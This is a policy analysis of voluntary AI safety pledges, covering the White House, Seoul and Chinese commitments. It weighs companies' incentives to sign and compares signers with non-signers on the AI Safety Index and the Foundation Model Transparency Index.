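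The G7 did not publish a list of signatories with the code, so for more than a year there was no official way to tell which companies were following it. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, launched a reporting system. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. By June 3, 2026, only three of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute examined had filed a report: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mistral had not, although it is based in France, a G7 member. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which are based in China, outside the G7, had not either. The sample includes no companies from Japan, which led the process, so it doesn't show whether any Japanese developers have filed reports.

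### The Chinese industry pledge

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its own safety commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists seventeen first signers. They include the country's largest technology companies (Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei), two state-owned telecom groups (China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom), and younger model developers (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The other six are SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, 360 and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

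The English translation uses registered company names, which makes some signers easy to miss. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything".

The six commitments cover safety teams and risk management, testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research. Singer argues that the Seoul text directly inspired them, because the two make some of the same promises, sometimes in identical language. He adds that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one. In November 2023, for example, it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI safety, two weeks after announcing its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

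The table compares the Chinese text with the White House and Seoul commitments.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Red-teaming by staff and outside experts for listed dangers | The same kinds of red-teaming, plus risk assessments before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before each release or update, with attention to reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance |
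| Disclosure | Public reports on significant new models | Public reports on models, and on how the company keeps its promises, unless this would create risks or reveal sensitive business information | Clear information on a model's capabilities, uses, limitations and risks |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | The same | No mention of weights, though signers promise access controls for business secrets |
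| Stopping conditions | None | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the company's own thresholds | None, though signers define "safety risk baselines" |
| Follow-up | None | Publish a safety framework by the next summit and explain later changes | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no deadline or named body |

The Chinese text is closer to the White House commitments than to the distinctive parts of the Seoul commitments. Its promises on red-teaming, reporting, societal research and socially useful AI all have counterparts among the eight practices that Seoul took from Washington. The Chinese signers did not promise to publish a safety framework or to abandon a model they can't make safe. A "risk baseline" might work like a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses one. Singer's claim of convergence is therefore right about testing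 and transparency but much weaker on limits.

He suggests that Beijing may see red lines as too restrictive while it is trying to grow the economy with AI and reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology sector. The Chinese commitments do go further than the White House ones on data and infrastructure. They also call for appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, which the White House commitments don't address. This subject matters more in China because its developers lead in open-weight models.

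The signatures may also mean more than those in Washington did. The alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and the think tank that announced the commitments belongs to the ministry. According to Singer, recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably expect a law to follow this pledge.

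There is less evidence about whether the companies have kept the promises. In a comment on AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a reader claims that DeepSeek and other companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had implemented the promises. Even if the reader is right, the companies were reporting on themselves, as the signers of the Seoul commitments do.

### Which foreign companies published a safety framework?

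The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, and only three were from foreign companies (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Nine of the eleven American signers had published one, compared with three of the nine foreign signers.

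METR found no framework from Mistral, TII, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count it among the twelve. The only American exceptions were Inflection and IBM, and IBM had summarized its existing practices.

Company size and technical position, rather than nationality, may explain this gap. Most of the American signers are either very large companies or frontier developers, with more staff to write frameworks and more critics demanding them. Some foreign signers could also argue that they had no frontier models to assess, because the Seoul text defines these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But every signer promised to publish a framework, and Cohere, G42 and Naver did so without leading the field.

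The three foreign frameworks differ considerably in substance. METR checked whether each framework had certain common elements, four of which correspond to promises in the Seoul text:

| Framework | Capability thresholds | Security for model weights | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | No |
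| Cohere | No | Yes | No | No |

G42's framework has all four elements. METR found no conditions for halting development, one of the four, in xAI's or Amazon's frameworks. G42 names biological threats and cyberattacks as the dangers it will monitor. Cohere's framework is mostly about risks to its business customers, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

Cohere also came last in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere scored 8%, against a median of 18% and a high of 34% for Anthropic. The criteria are demanding, since a company that adopted the best practices found anywhere in the group would still have scored only 54%. They also measure what a company has written down, which may differ from what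 it does. Cohere could fairly object that a standard built around catastrophes doesn't suit a seller of business software, but its promise in Seoul to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" weakens that objection.

The two best-known foreign holdouts had still not published a framework by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral was more than a year past the deadline and ranked last among the nine developers the institute graded overall. It has signed the EU code of practice, under which companies supply their frameworks to regulators, so it may have prepared one without publishing it.

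Z.ai is a more surprising case, because it was otherwise the most open of the three Chinese companies in the index. It was the only one to answer the institute's survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only head of any of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Yet the company had not published the framework it promised in 2024. Alibaba and DeepSeek had no framework either, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments, which included the promise to publish one.

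### Companies on none of the lists

Four of the five foreign developers in Epoch's June 2025 count of models trained at roughly the scale of GPT-4 have signed at least one AI pledge. Mistral signed in Seoul, Huawei signed the Chinese pledge, as did ByteDance's cloud business, and Zhipu signed both. The fifth, Saudi Aramco, is on none of the White House, Seoul or Chinese lists, and Saudi Arabia was not among the twenty governments that Washington consulted.

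Moonshot is the most important company missing from the White House list. It made the highest-scoring model of any company outside the list in Epoch's September 2026 data. It also did not sign in Seoul and was not among the first seventeen signers of the Chinese pledge. Two other Chinese model developers, Xiaomi and StepFun, were also missing from those seventeen. There is no documentation of why Moonshot stayed out or whether anyone asked it to join. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and signed the Chinese pledge, but Alibaba's signature does not commit the companies it invests in. Moonshot still has to follow China's rules for public chatbots.

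Most of the American companies that never signed the White House commitments, including Databricks, Midjourney and Hugging Face, are also missing from the Seoul list.

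## What does a company gain or lose by signing?

For most companies, signing the White House commitments was a small burden and brought few benefits that non-signers didn't share. If the promises made a strict AI law less likely, every developer gained, including xAI and Moonshot, which never signed. Only the signers got their names on the list and perhaps some goodwill from officials. In exchange, they took on the work of keeping eight promises and some legal risk if they broke them. A company could limit both the work and the risk because nobody checked whether it kept its promises.

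### Reputation, access and the chance of a law

Governments made voluntary agreements with polluting industries for decades before they made them with AI companies. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, noted in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) that such agreements tend to be popular with the companies they affect, and that governments can use them when other measures face strong political opposition. Delmas and Terlaak (2001), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, list three possible gains for a company: a lighter regulatory burden, the chance to develop new skills before its competitors, and a way to advertise its good conduct to customers. Better access to officials is a plausible fourth.

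Part of a company's reputation depends on its industry. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A few well-publicized disasters, above all the Union Carbide plant accident that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, damaged companies that had nothing to do with them. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes appear in industries that the public and government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. She also notes that companies can get many of an association's collective benefits without joining it.

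The signer alone gains a place on the list, or at least avoids being conspicuously missing from it. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy ran the Climate Challenge, a voluntary program in which electric utilities promised to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Nine months after the launch, a nonprofit named the utility Virginia Power one of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*). Apple got much milder treatment in July 2023, when the press noticed that it had not signed the White House commitments.

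Access is harder to measure. The first utilities to join the Climate Challenge had spent more than a year negotiating its rules with the government, so they could shape what they signed. The first seven AI companies may have had similar influence over the White House text. But the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had already met the president's team in May 2023, two months before their companies signed, so they evidently didn't need to sign to get a meeting. A smaller company such as Cohere had more access to gain, though any it gained was tied to one administration. After the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the incoming leadership already appeared allied with certain companies and might not invite the others back for discussions.

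The largest potential gain is a lower chance of an expensive law. The Department of Energy came close to offering this in the Climate Challenge, writing on its website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". It also suggested that utilities might get credit for early cuts if cuts later became compulsory. In Germany, the main industry associations agreed in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signaled that it would hold off on an energy tax. Böhringer and Rutherford, who study the economics of climate policy, write that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

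The Biden White House made no such offer, since it presented the AI commitments as a step toward binding rules. Signing might even have made a law more likely by helping officials agree on a text, and Biden's executive order did build on the commitments. Some of the largest signatories might not have minded. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite earlier work suggesting that chemical companies that had already paid for safety improvements backed an industry code partly to impose costs on their competitors. An AI lab with an established red team could likewise benefit from a law that forced its rivals to build one.

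A pledge can head off a law only if that law might otherwise pass. *Voluntary approaches in climate policy* compares a 1998 promise by European carmakers to cut the emissions of new cars with a similar 2002 Swiss promise on fuel consumption. Both performed poorly, and interviews with Swiss importers and industry experts pointed to strategic behavior and the lack of a credible threat. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models such a threat mathematically, with both the strictness of the law and its chance of passing depending on politics. When Apple signed, in an election year, the threat of a federal AI law was weak.

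### An invented example of free-riding

A made-up example shows why one company signs and another leaves it to others. Suppose each signature lowers the chance of a strict AI law by one percentage point, and the law would cost a small developer $100 million and a large one $1 billion. Each signature is then worth $1 million to the small developer and $10 million to the large one.

Suppose that signing costs either company $3 million in staff time, testing and legal risk. The large developer signs because it gains a net $7 million even if no other company does. The small developer would lose $2 million by signing, so it stays out, but it still gains $1 million from the large developer's signature. If fifteen other companies sign, the small developer gains $15 million by staying out, compared with $13 million if it signs too.

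This is free-riding, and it can leave everyone worse off. If there were ten small developers and no large ones, and all ten signed, the chance of the law passing would fall by ten points. That would be worth $10 million to each company, or $7 million after costs. But whatever the others do, each company does $2 million better by not signing, so none of them signs and each misses out on the $7 million.

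The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965. As King and Lenox summarize his argument, large groups need sanctions to overcome free-riding, but a group can manage without them if one or a few members value the result enough to contribute more than their share. They give the chemical company Du Pont as an example, because its own reputation made up so much of the industry's. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were in a similar position in 2023.

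A minimum number of signers can also solve the problem. If the government promised to drop the bill only if all ten small developers signed, each signature would decide whether every company got its $10 million, so signing would be worth the $3 million. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, a theoretical paper on pollution, reaches a similar conclusion for companies that compete in the same market. In its model, when everyone benefits equally, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. When signers benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a rule on minimum participation. The White House set neither a target nor a minimum.

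The example leaves out private benefits. If a place on the list were worth more than $2 million to the small developer, perhaps because it reassured customers, the company would sign. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash build their theory of voluntary programs around such benefits. They treat a program as a club that gives its members a label outsiders can't use. The label isn't worth much unless members have to earn it, for example through outside audits, published results or penalties. The White House list offered a label, since only signatories could claim to be on it, but it had none of these measures.

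### The cost of keeping the promises

The $3 million in the example stands for whatever a signatory decides to spend. According to Wang and colleagues, a company can respond to a voluntary measure by declining to take part, claiming to take part without doing what the government recommends, doing only some of it, or doing it in a way that nobody can verify. Only declining keeps a company off the list. When signing costs almost nothing, free-riders have little reason to stay out, because they can sign and do nothing more.

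Many of the promises also covered work companies were probably going to do anyway, FedScoop reported. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, told FedScoop that the promises were broad and not "game-changing commitments". The extra cost was small for a company that already tested its models and ran a bug bounty. Wang and colleagues see some advantages for companies in the flexibility of voluntary measures, which let them try different methods and use the same practices in several countries.

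They also identify a cost that a company can't control. Some of the promises work only if other companies act too, and a voluntary measure is less likely to reorganize a supply chain. A watermark helps people only if the sites where images circulate can read it, so a company could spend a lot on marking its images for little benefit.

Signing also didn't commit a company to supporting regulation. When FedScoop asked IBM in late 2024 whether it would keep its promises, it replied with a statement supporting transparent AI and opposing "burdensome regulations", including mandatory outside audits. That is consistent with using a pledge as a less demanding alternative to law, though IBM might have held the same view even if it hadn't signed.

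### What happens if a company breaks its word?

The main legal risk in the United States is a deception claim by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to the law firm Reed Smith's note *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's choice.

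Like Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm saw a risk in signing. Four days after the first wave of companies signed, it published *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), whose full title also calls the promises "enforceable by the FTC".

Suppose a signatory tells business customers on its website that it protects its unreleased model weights as it promised the White House, but it has no program to detect insider threats. In a claim against the company, the FTC would point to that statement. It would then have to show that a reasonable customer would take the statement to mean that such a program existed, and that the promise mattered to the customer's decision. A bank choosing an AI supplier might well care about the promise, but someone picking a chatbot for homework probably would not.

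The case gets harder if the company never mentioned the promise to customers. The official announcements came from the White House, and Apple does not seem to have publicized its signature, so it would be harder to pursue than a company that repeated the promises in its marketing. The FTC has warned that companies selling access to AI models must keep commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. But it is unclear whether a promise to the president counts as a commitment to customers.

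The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over the White House commitments. Its closest precedents are its privacy actions against GoodRx and BetterHelp, which allegedly disclosed people's data for targeted advertising after promising to keep it confidential. Those cases were much easier than one about red-teaming would be, because the promises were specific and made directly to users, and the data was sensitive.

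In its AI cases under Biden, the FTC concentrated on what companies claimed their products could do. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes Operation AI Comply, an enforcement sweep against "AI washing", or deceptive claims about what AI can do. The Trump administration later told the agency to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to reconsider existing orders that did so. That probably made a case over a safety promise even less likely for a while.

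In July 2026, however, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would interpret AI companies' promises broadly. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the agency's position that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems produce the most accurate output they can. Under that position, secretly designing a system to pursue other aims could be deceptive. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, examined major AI providers' statements and concluded in its comments that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcing this. The proposal is not final, and it covers biased answers, not safety testing. But if an implied promise is enough for a deception claim, a company that signed nothing is also exposed, and signing adds less to the risk.

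On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026), one day after technology leaders signed a new voluntary accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

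The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. A case over a broken safety promise would also compare what a company did with what it told the public. The day before the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, so the FTC isn't the only possible enforcer. Nothing public connects either action to the 2023 commitments.

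Signing in 2023 or 2024 probably added little legal risk. To use invented numbers again, if signing added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a case costing $100 million, the expected cost would be $100,000. Companies that advertised their safety work heavily faced a higher risk, but they would have faced most of it without signing.

### What happened in older voluntary programs

The best-studied comparison is Responsible Care, which the main American trade association for chemical companies created in October 1989. Prakash (2000), in *Responsible Care*, describes a code that the association developed, monitored and enforced itself. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but set its own targets for cutting pollution and graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove,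 but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using a federal database of toxic chemical releases. They had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then measured whether each facility released more or less than expected for its size and industry.

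King and Lenox first looked at which companies joined. Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, more focused on chemicals, or better known. (To measure how well known a company was, they asked business students whether they recognized it or its brands.) This fits the invented example, because those companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, which size alone can't explain. King and Lenox suggest that these companies wanted protection, since activists, regulators and lawyers were more likely to target them.

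Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis, they improved more slowly. In a stricter test that tracks changes within each company, the difference was not statistically significant, though that test depends on the small number of companies that joined or left after 1990. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After the program began, non-members increased their yearly cuts by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program turned public attention toward the companies outside it.

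Members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier in these findings. The database also omits parts of the codes, such as emergency planning. By 2002 the association had replaced its codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Lenox adds in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so no single company bears the full consequences of its own neglect.

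King and Lenox contrast the chemical program with one in nuclear power, where the industry's own body had the backing of a federal regulator that could inspect plants and shut them down. Potoski and Prakash found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that requires outside audits, cut their emissions faster than uncertified plants.

The Climate Challenge is a closer match for the White House list, because the government took part in it and companies could join at different times. It ran from 1995 to 2000, after the Clinton administration had begun looking into limits on emissions. Participants set their own goals and could leave without penalty. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities that produced 61% of the electricity from American utilities. Sixty-two joined at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995,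 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out.

Utilities that joined might have been different to begin with, so a simple comparison of emissions would be misleading. Delmas and Montes-Sancho therefore first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, based on factors such as its size, its past spending on pollution controls and the politics of its state. They then used those estimates to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

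Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants, but late joiners and participants as a group did not. Early joiners also faced more pressure. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, to spend more on regulatory proceedings, and to be among the largest sellers in their state. They had invested more in pollution controls before the program started, whereas late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined.

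Delmas and Montes-Sancho argue that late joiners took part mostly for show. A company that joins an established program can associate itself with respected early members while attracting less scrutiny. But the sample included only 21 late joiners, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that they did nothing.

Early joiners had good reason to tolerate this, because their own pledge would have looked worse if the others had left. The same may be true of the AI commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic gain little by drawing attention to a signatory that does less, and neither can remove one.

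### How the comparison applies to three kinds of company

The gains and losses from signing differ most among a late joiner with a new product, a young rival of the leading companies, and a company based outside the United States.

| | Late joiner with a new product | Young rival of the incumbents | Company outside the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of an American AI law | Jumps at the product launch | Low at first, then rises quickly | Limited to its American business |
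| Value of a place on the list | Highest around the launch | Mixed, since it shares the list with rivals | Low unless it has American customers |
| Value of access to officials | Low if it is already large | High if relations are good | Lower than access to its own government |
| Legal risk in the United States | Low if it says little about the pledge | Grows with its sales | Mostly limited to its American customers |
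| Likely choice | Sign at the launch and do little more | Wait | Stay out, or sign if it sells in America |

Apple signed late, after its June 2024 launch gave it a product that an AI law could affect and a safety pledge could make seem more trustworthy. But the sixteenth signature could hardly have changed the odds of a law passing, which suggests that goodwill was the main gain. Apple could earn goodwill in Washington at little legal risk by quietly letting the White House announce the signature. This fits the pattern of late joiners in the Climate Challenge, as does Apple's low score from Wang and colleagues, though one company can't show that the pattern holds for AI.

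xAI is the young rival. When the first two waves signed, it had no product for a law to affect, and rules aimed at the most powerful models might even have helped it by slowing down the companies ahead of it. The comparison therefore predicts that xAI would wait and benefit from the others' signatures. That matches the White House list but not xAI's other choices. It signed the Seoul commitments, which promised more, and Musk supported a binding California bill that would have applied to his own company. A free-rider would have avoided both.

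Other young companies don't fit either. Inflection, founded in 2022, signed in the first wave alongside Google and Microsoft, though an American law could not have cost it nearly as much. It must have had another reason. It may have wanted the standing that came from appearing beside the largest companies, or its founders may have agreed with the promises.

The comparison works best for foreign companies, most of which had less to fear from an American law and less reason to court American officials. They also benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without signing. Samsung is an exception, because it sells phones to Americans and had generative features on them before Apple did. By this reasoning it had at least as much cause to sign as Apple, but it never signed the White House commitments, although it did sign the separate ones made in Seoul.

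### Where the comparison fails

The biggest problem with comparing signers and non-signers is that it assumes each company had a choice. Stability AI and Midjourney both made image generators, faced the same possible rules and had similar reasons to want a better reputation. Stability AI signed and Midjourney did not, with no obvious difference in what they stood to gain or lose. The White House may have asked only one of them.

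The gains and losses are also hard to compare because both are probably small. If a company gains and loses almost nothing by signing, minor matters can settle the decision, such as a call from an official, a product launch that month or the chief executive's feelings about the president. Most of the gains are also guesses, because no one has measured how many customers a signature attracted or how much it changed the odds of a law passing.

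The comparison also doesn't account for people who sign because they believe in the promises. Delmas and Montes-Sancho mention this motive, and it is plausible for companies whose founders have worried publicly about AI for years. It is also hard to separate from self-interest, since a company that already does the work can sign sincerely and give up little.

If signing was as small a burden as it looks, almost every invited company should have accepted. No refusal is on record, which is consistent with this, but there is also no record of an invitation to any company that didn't sign.

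## Do companies that signed behave differently from those that did not?

Signatories score better on average than other companies in the two indexes that grade both groups, but most of that advantage probably existed before they signed. They lead clearly in the AI Safety Index and less clearly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Neither index existed when the first two waves of companies signed, so we can't tell from them how much those companies changed.

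### What a fair comparison needs

Wang and colleagues graded only signatories. The average score of about 53% may be far higher than Midjourney or Mistral would have scored, or no higher. A fair comparison has to apply the same measure to companies that signed and companies that did not, before and after signing.

Scores taken only after signing cannot show whether signing changed a company's behavior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that signatories score 60 a year after signing and other companies score 40. If the scores beforehand were 50 and 40, the signatories gained ten points while the others gained none, and signing may be the reason. If the scores were already 60 and 40, signing did not cause the gap, which is a selection effect.

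Nobody seems to have measured how the companies behaved before they signed. The first Transparency Index came out in October 2023, a month after the second wave of companies signed, and the Future of Life Institute's first AI Safety Index followed in November 2024. Neither index has graded Apple.

Together, the latest editions also cover only six of the sixteen signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both, and Amazon and IBM are only in the Transparency Index. The ten missing companies include the five that Wang and colleagues scored lowest (Apple, Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI), so both indexes probably make the signatories as a group look better than they are.

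### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside reviewers gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, judging companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

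| Company | White House signatory? | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Current harms grade | Answered the 2026 survey? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
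| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | No | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | No |

In 2026 all four signatories scored higher than all five non-signatories, with averages of 2.07 and 0.64. The signatories' scores spanned 1.34 points, and the non-signatories' spanned 0.55. Meta's score was closer to that of Z.ai, the highest-scoring non-signatory, than to Google DeepMind's.

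This clean split is new. xAI ranked ahead of Meta in July 2025 and again in the December 2025 edition, when xAI was fourth and Meta sixth. Neither company's White House status changed between editions, so something else changed their rankings. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and criticized xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexualized images of minors.

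Companies also get credit in the index for signing. Its information-sharing domain includes indicators for the Seoul commitments, the EU code and G7 reporting, but not for the White House commitments. Reviewers gave companies with no safety framework some credit for pledges they had signed. Without the information-sharing domain, the letter grades average about 1.8 for the signatories and about 0.3 for the others, so that domain's indicators don't create the gap.

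The survey is harder to adjust for. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, none of which signed, did not answer it. The Future of Life Institute used it to ask about matters companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing policies and financial ties to outside testers, so reviewers had less to credit when a company did not answer. Companies with a policy team that deals with outsiders may be more likely both to sign pledges and to fill in questionnaires, whether or not they build safer models.

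Signers' and non-signers' grades overlap most in the domain on current harms, which covers results more than stated policies. It includes safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy and companies' records of serious incidents. Meta, a signer, got a D-, the same as DeepSeek and below Alibaba and Z.ai.

Nationality also complicates the comparison. All four signatories are American, while the non-signatories are three Chinese companies, one French company and xAI, which is American. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules they face in China. With only one American non-signatory, the index can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of being an established American developer.

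The grading itself has also drawn objections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. If Mistral is right, the approach would lower the non-signatories' average, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish model weights too.

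### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A second comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Every company could dispute its score before publication.

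| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores out of 100 | IBM 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 |
| Average | 48 | 35 |
| Distance from top to bottom | 64 points | 58 points |

(The paper gives two different scores each for Anthropic and Meta. The ones in the table match its published average for all thirteen companies.)

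The signatories score 13 points higher on average, but the spread within each group is more than four times that. Much of the lead comes from IBM, which has the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the signatories average 38, less than four points ahead. Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell language models to businesses and never signed, scored higher than every signatory except IBM.

Whether a company sells its models mainly to businesses explains more of the variation in scores than whether it signed. The four companies that do (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, and the other nine average 29. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Among these four companies, the two signatories average 67 and the two non-signatories 69. Signing is associated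 with a higher score only among the other nine, where signatories average 38 and non-signatories 21.

Many signatories did not take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and Stability AI did not reply. One company that declined, which the paper doesn't name, said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. According to the paper, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The White House commitments did not require companies to answer academics, but signing did not make these companies eager for outside scrutiny.

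The overall score covers many subjects that the White House promises never mentioned. Breaking it down by topic gives the best evidence in either index that signing mattered:

| Topic | Signatories' average | Non-signatories' average | Do the White House promises cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 50% | 17% | Yes |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 57% | 20% | Partly |
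| Monitoring after release, including bug bounties | 60% | 29% | Partly |
| Where the training data came from | 36% | 26% | No |
| Computing power used in training | 24% | 27% | No |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size | 33% | 43% | No |

Signatories are far ahead on the topics closest to their promises and roughly level or behind on the others. Leaving out IBM lowers their average on every topic, but the pattern remains. If signatories were simply more open companies, they should also lead on computing power and model size.

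Another explanation for the pattern is that five of the six signatories are large consumer-facing or cloud companies, with the staff to write risk policies and strong reasons to keep technical details secret. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing training data, and that companies may see computing power as a competitive advantage. Google and OpenAI would have had those incentives even if they had signed nothing.

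### Did careful companies sign first?

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed at least part of the EU code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on transparency, on average, than those that had not. The code came out midway through their 2025 work, and they believe it had not yet affected companies' transparency. Even so, the gap was almost as large as the 13-point gap for the White House list.

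This supports the view that more transparent companies are more likely to sign. It isn't proof, because the groups are small, IBM raises the signers' average in both comparisons, and the White House commitments had two years to affect signers' behavior. But a gap of this size could exist even if signing had no effect.

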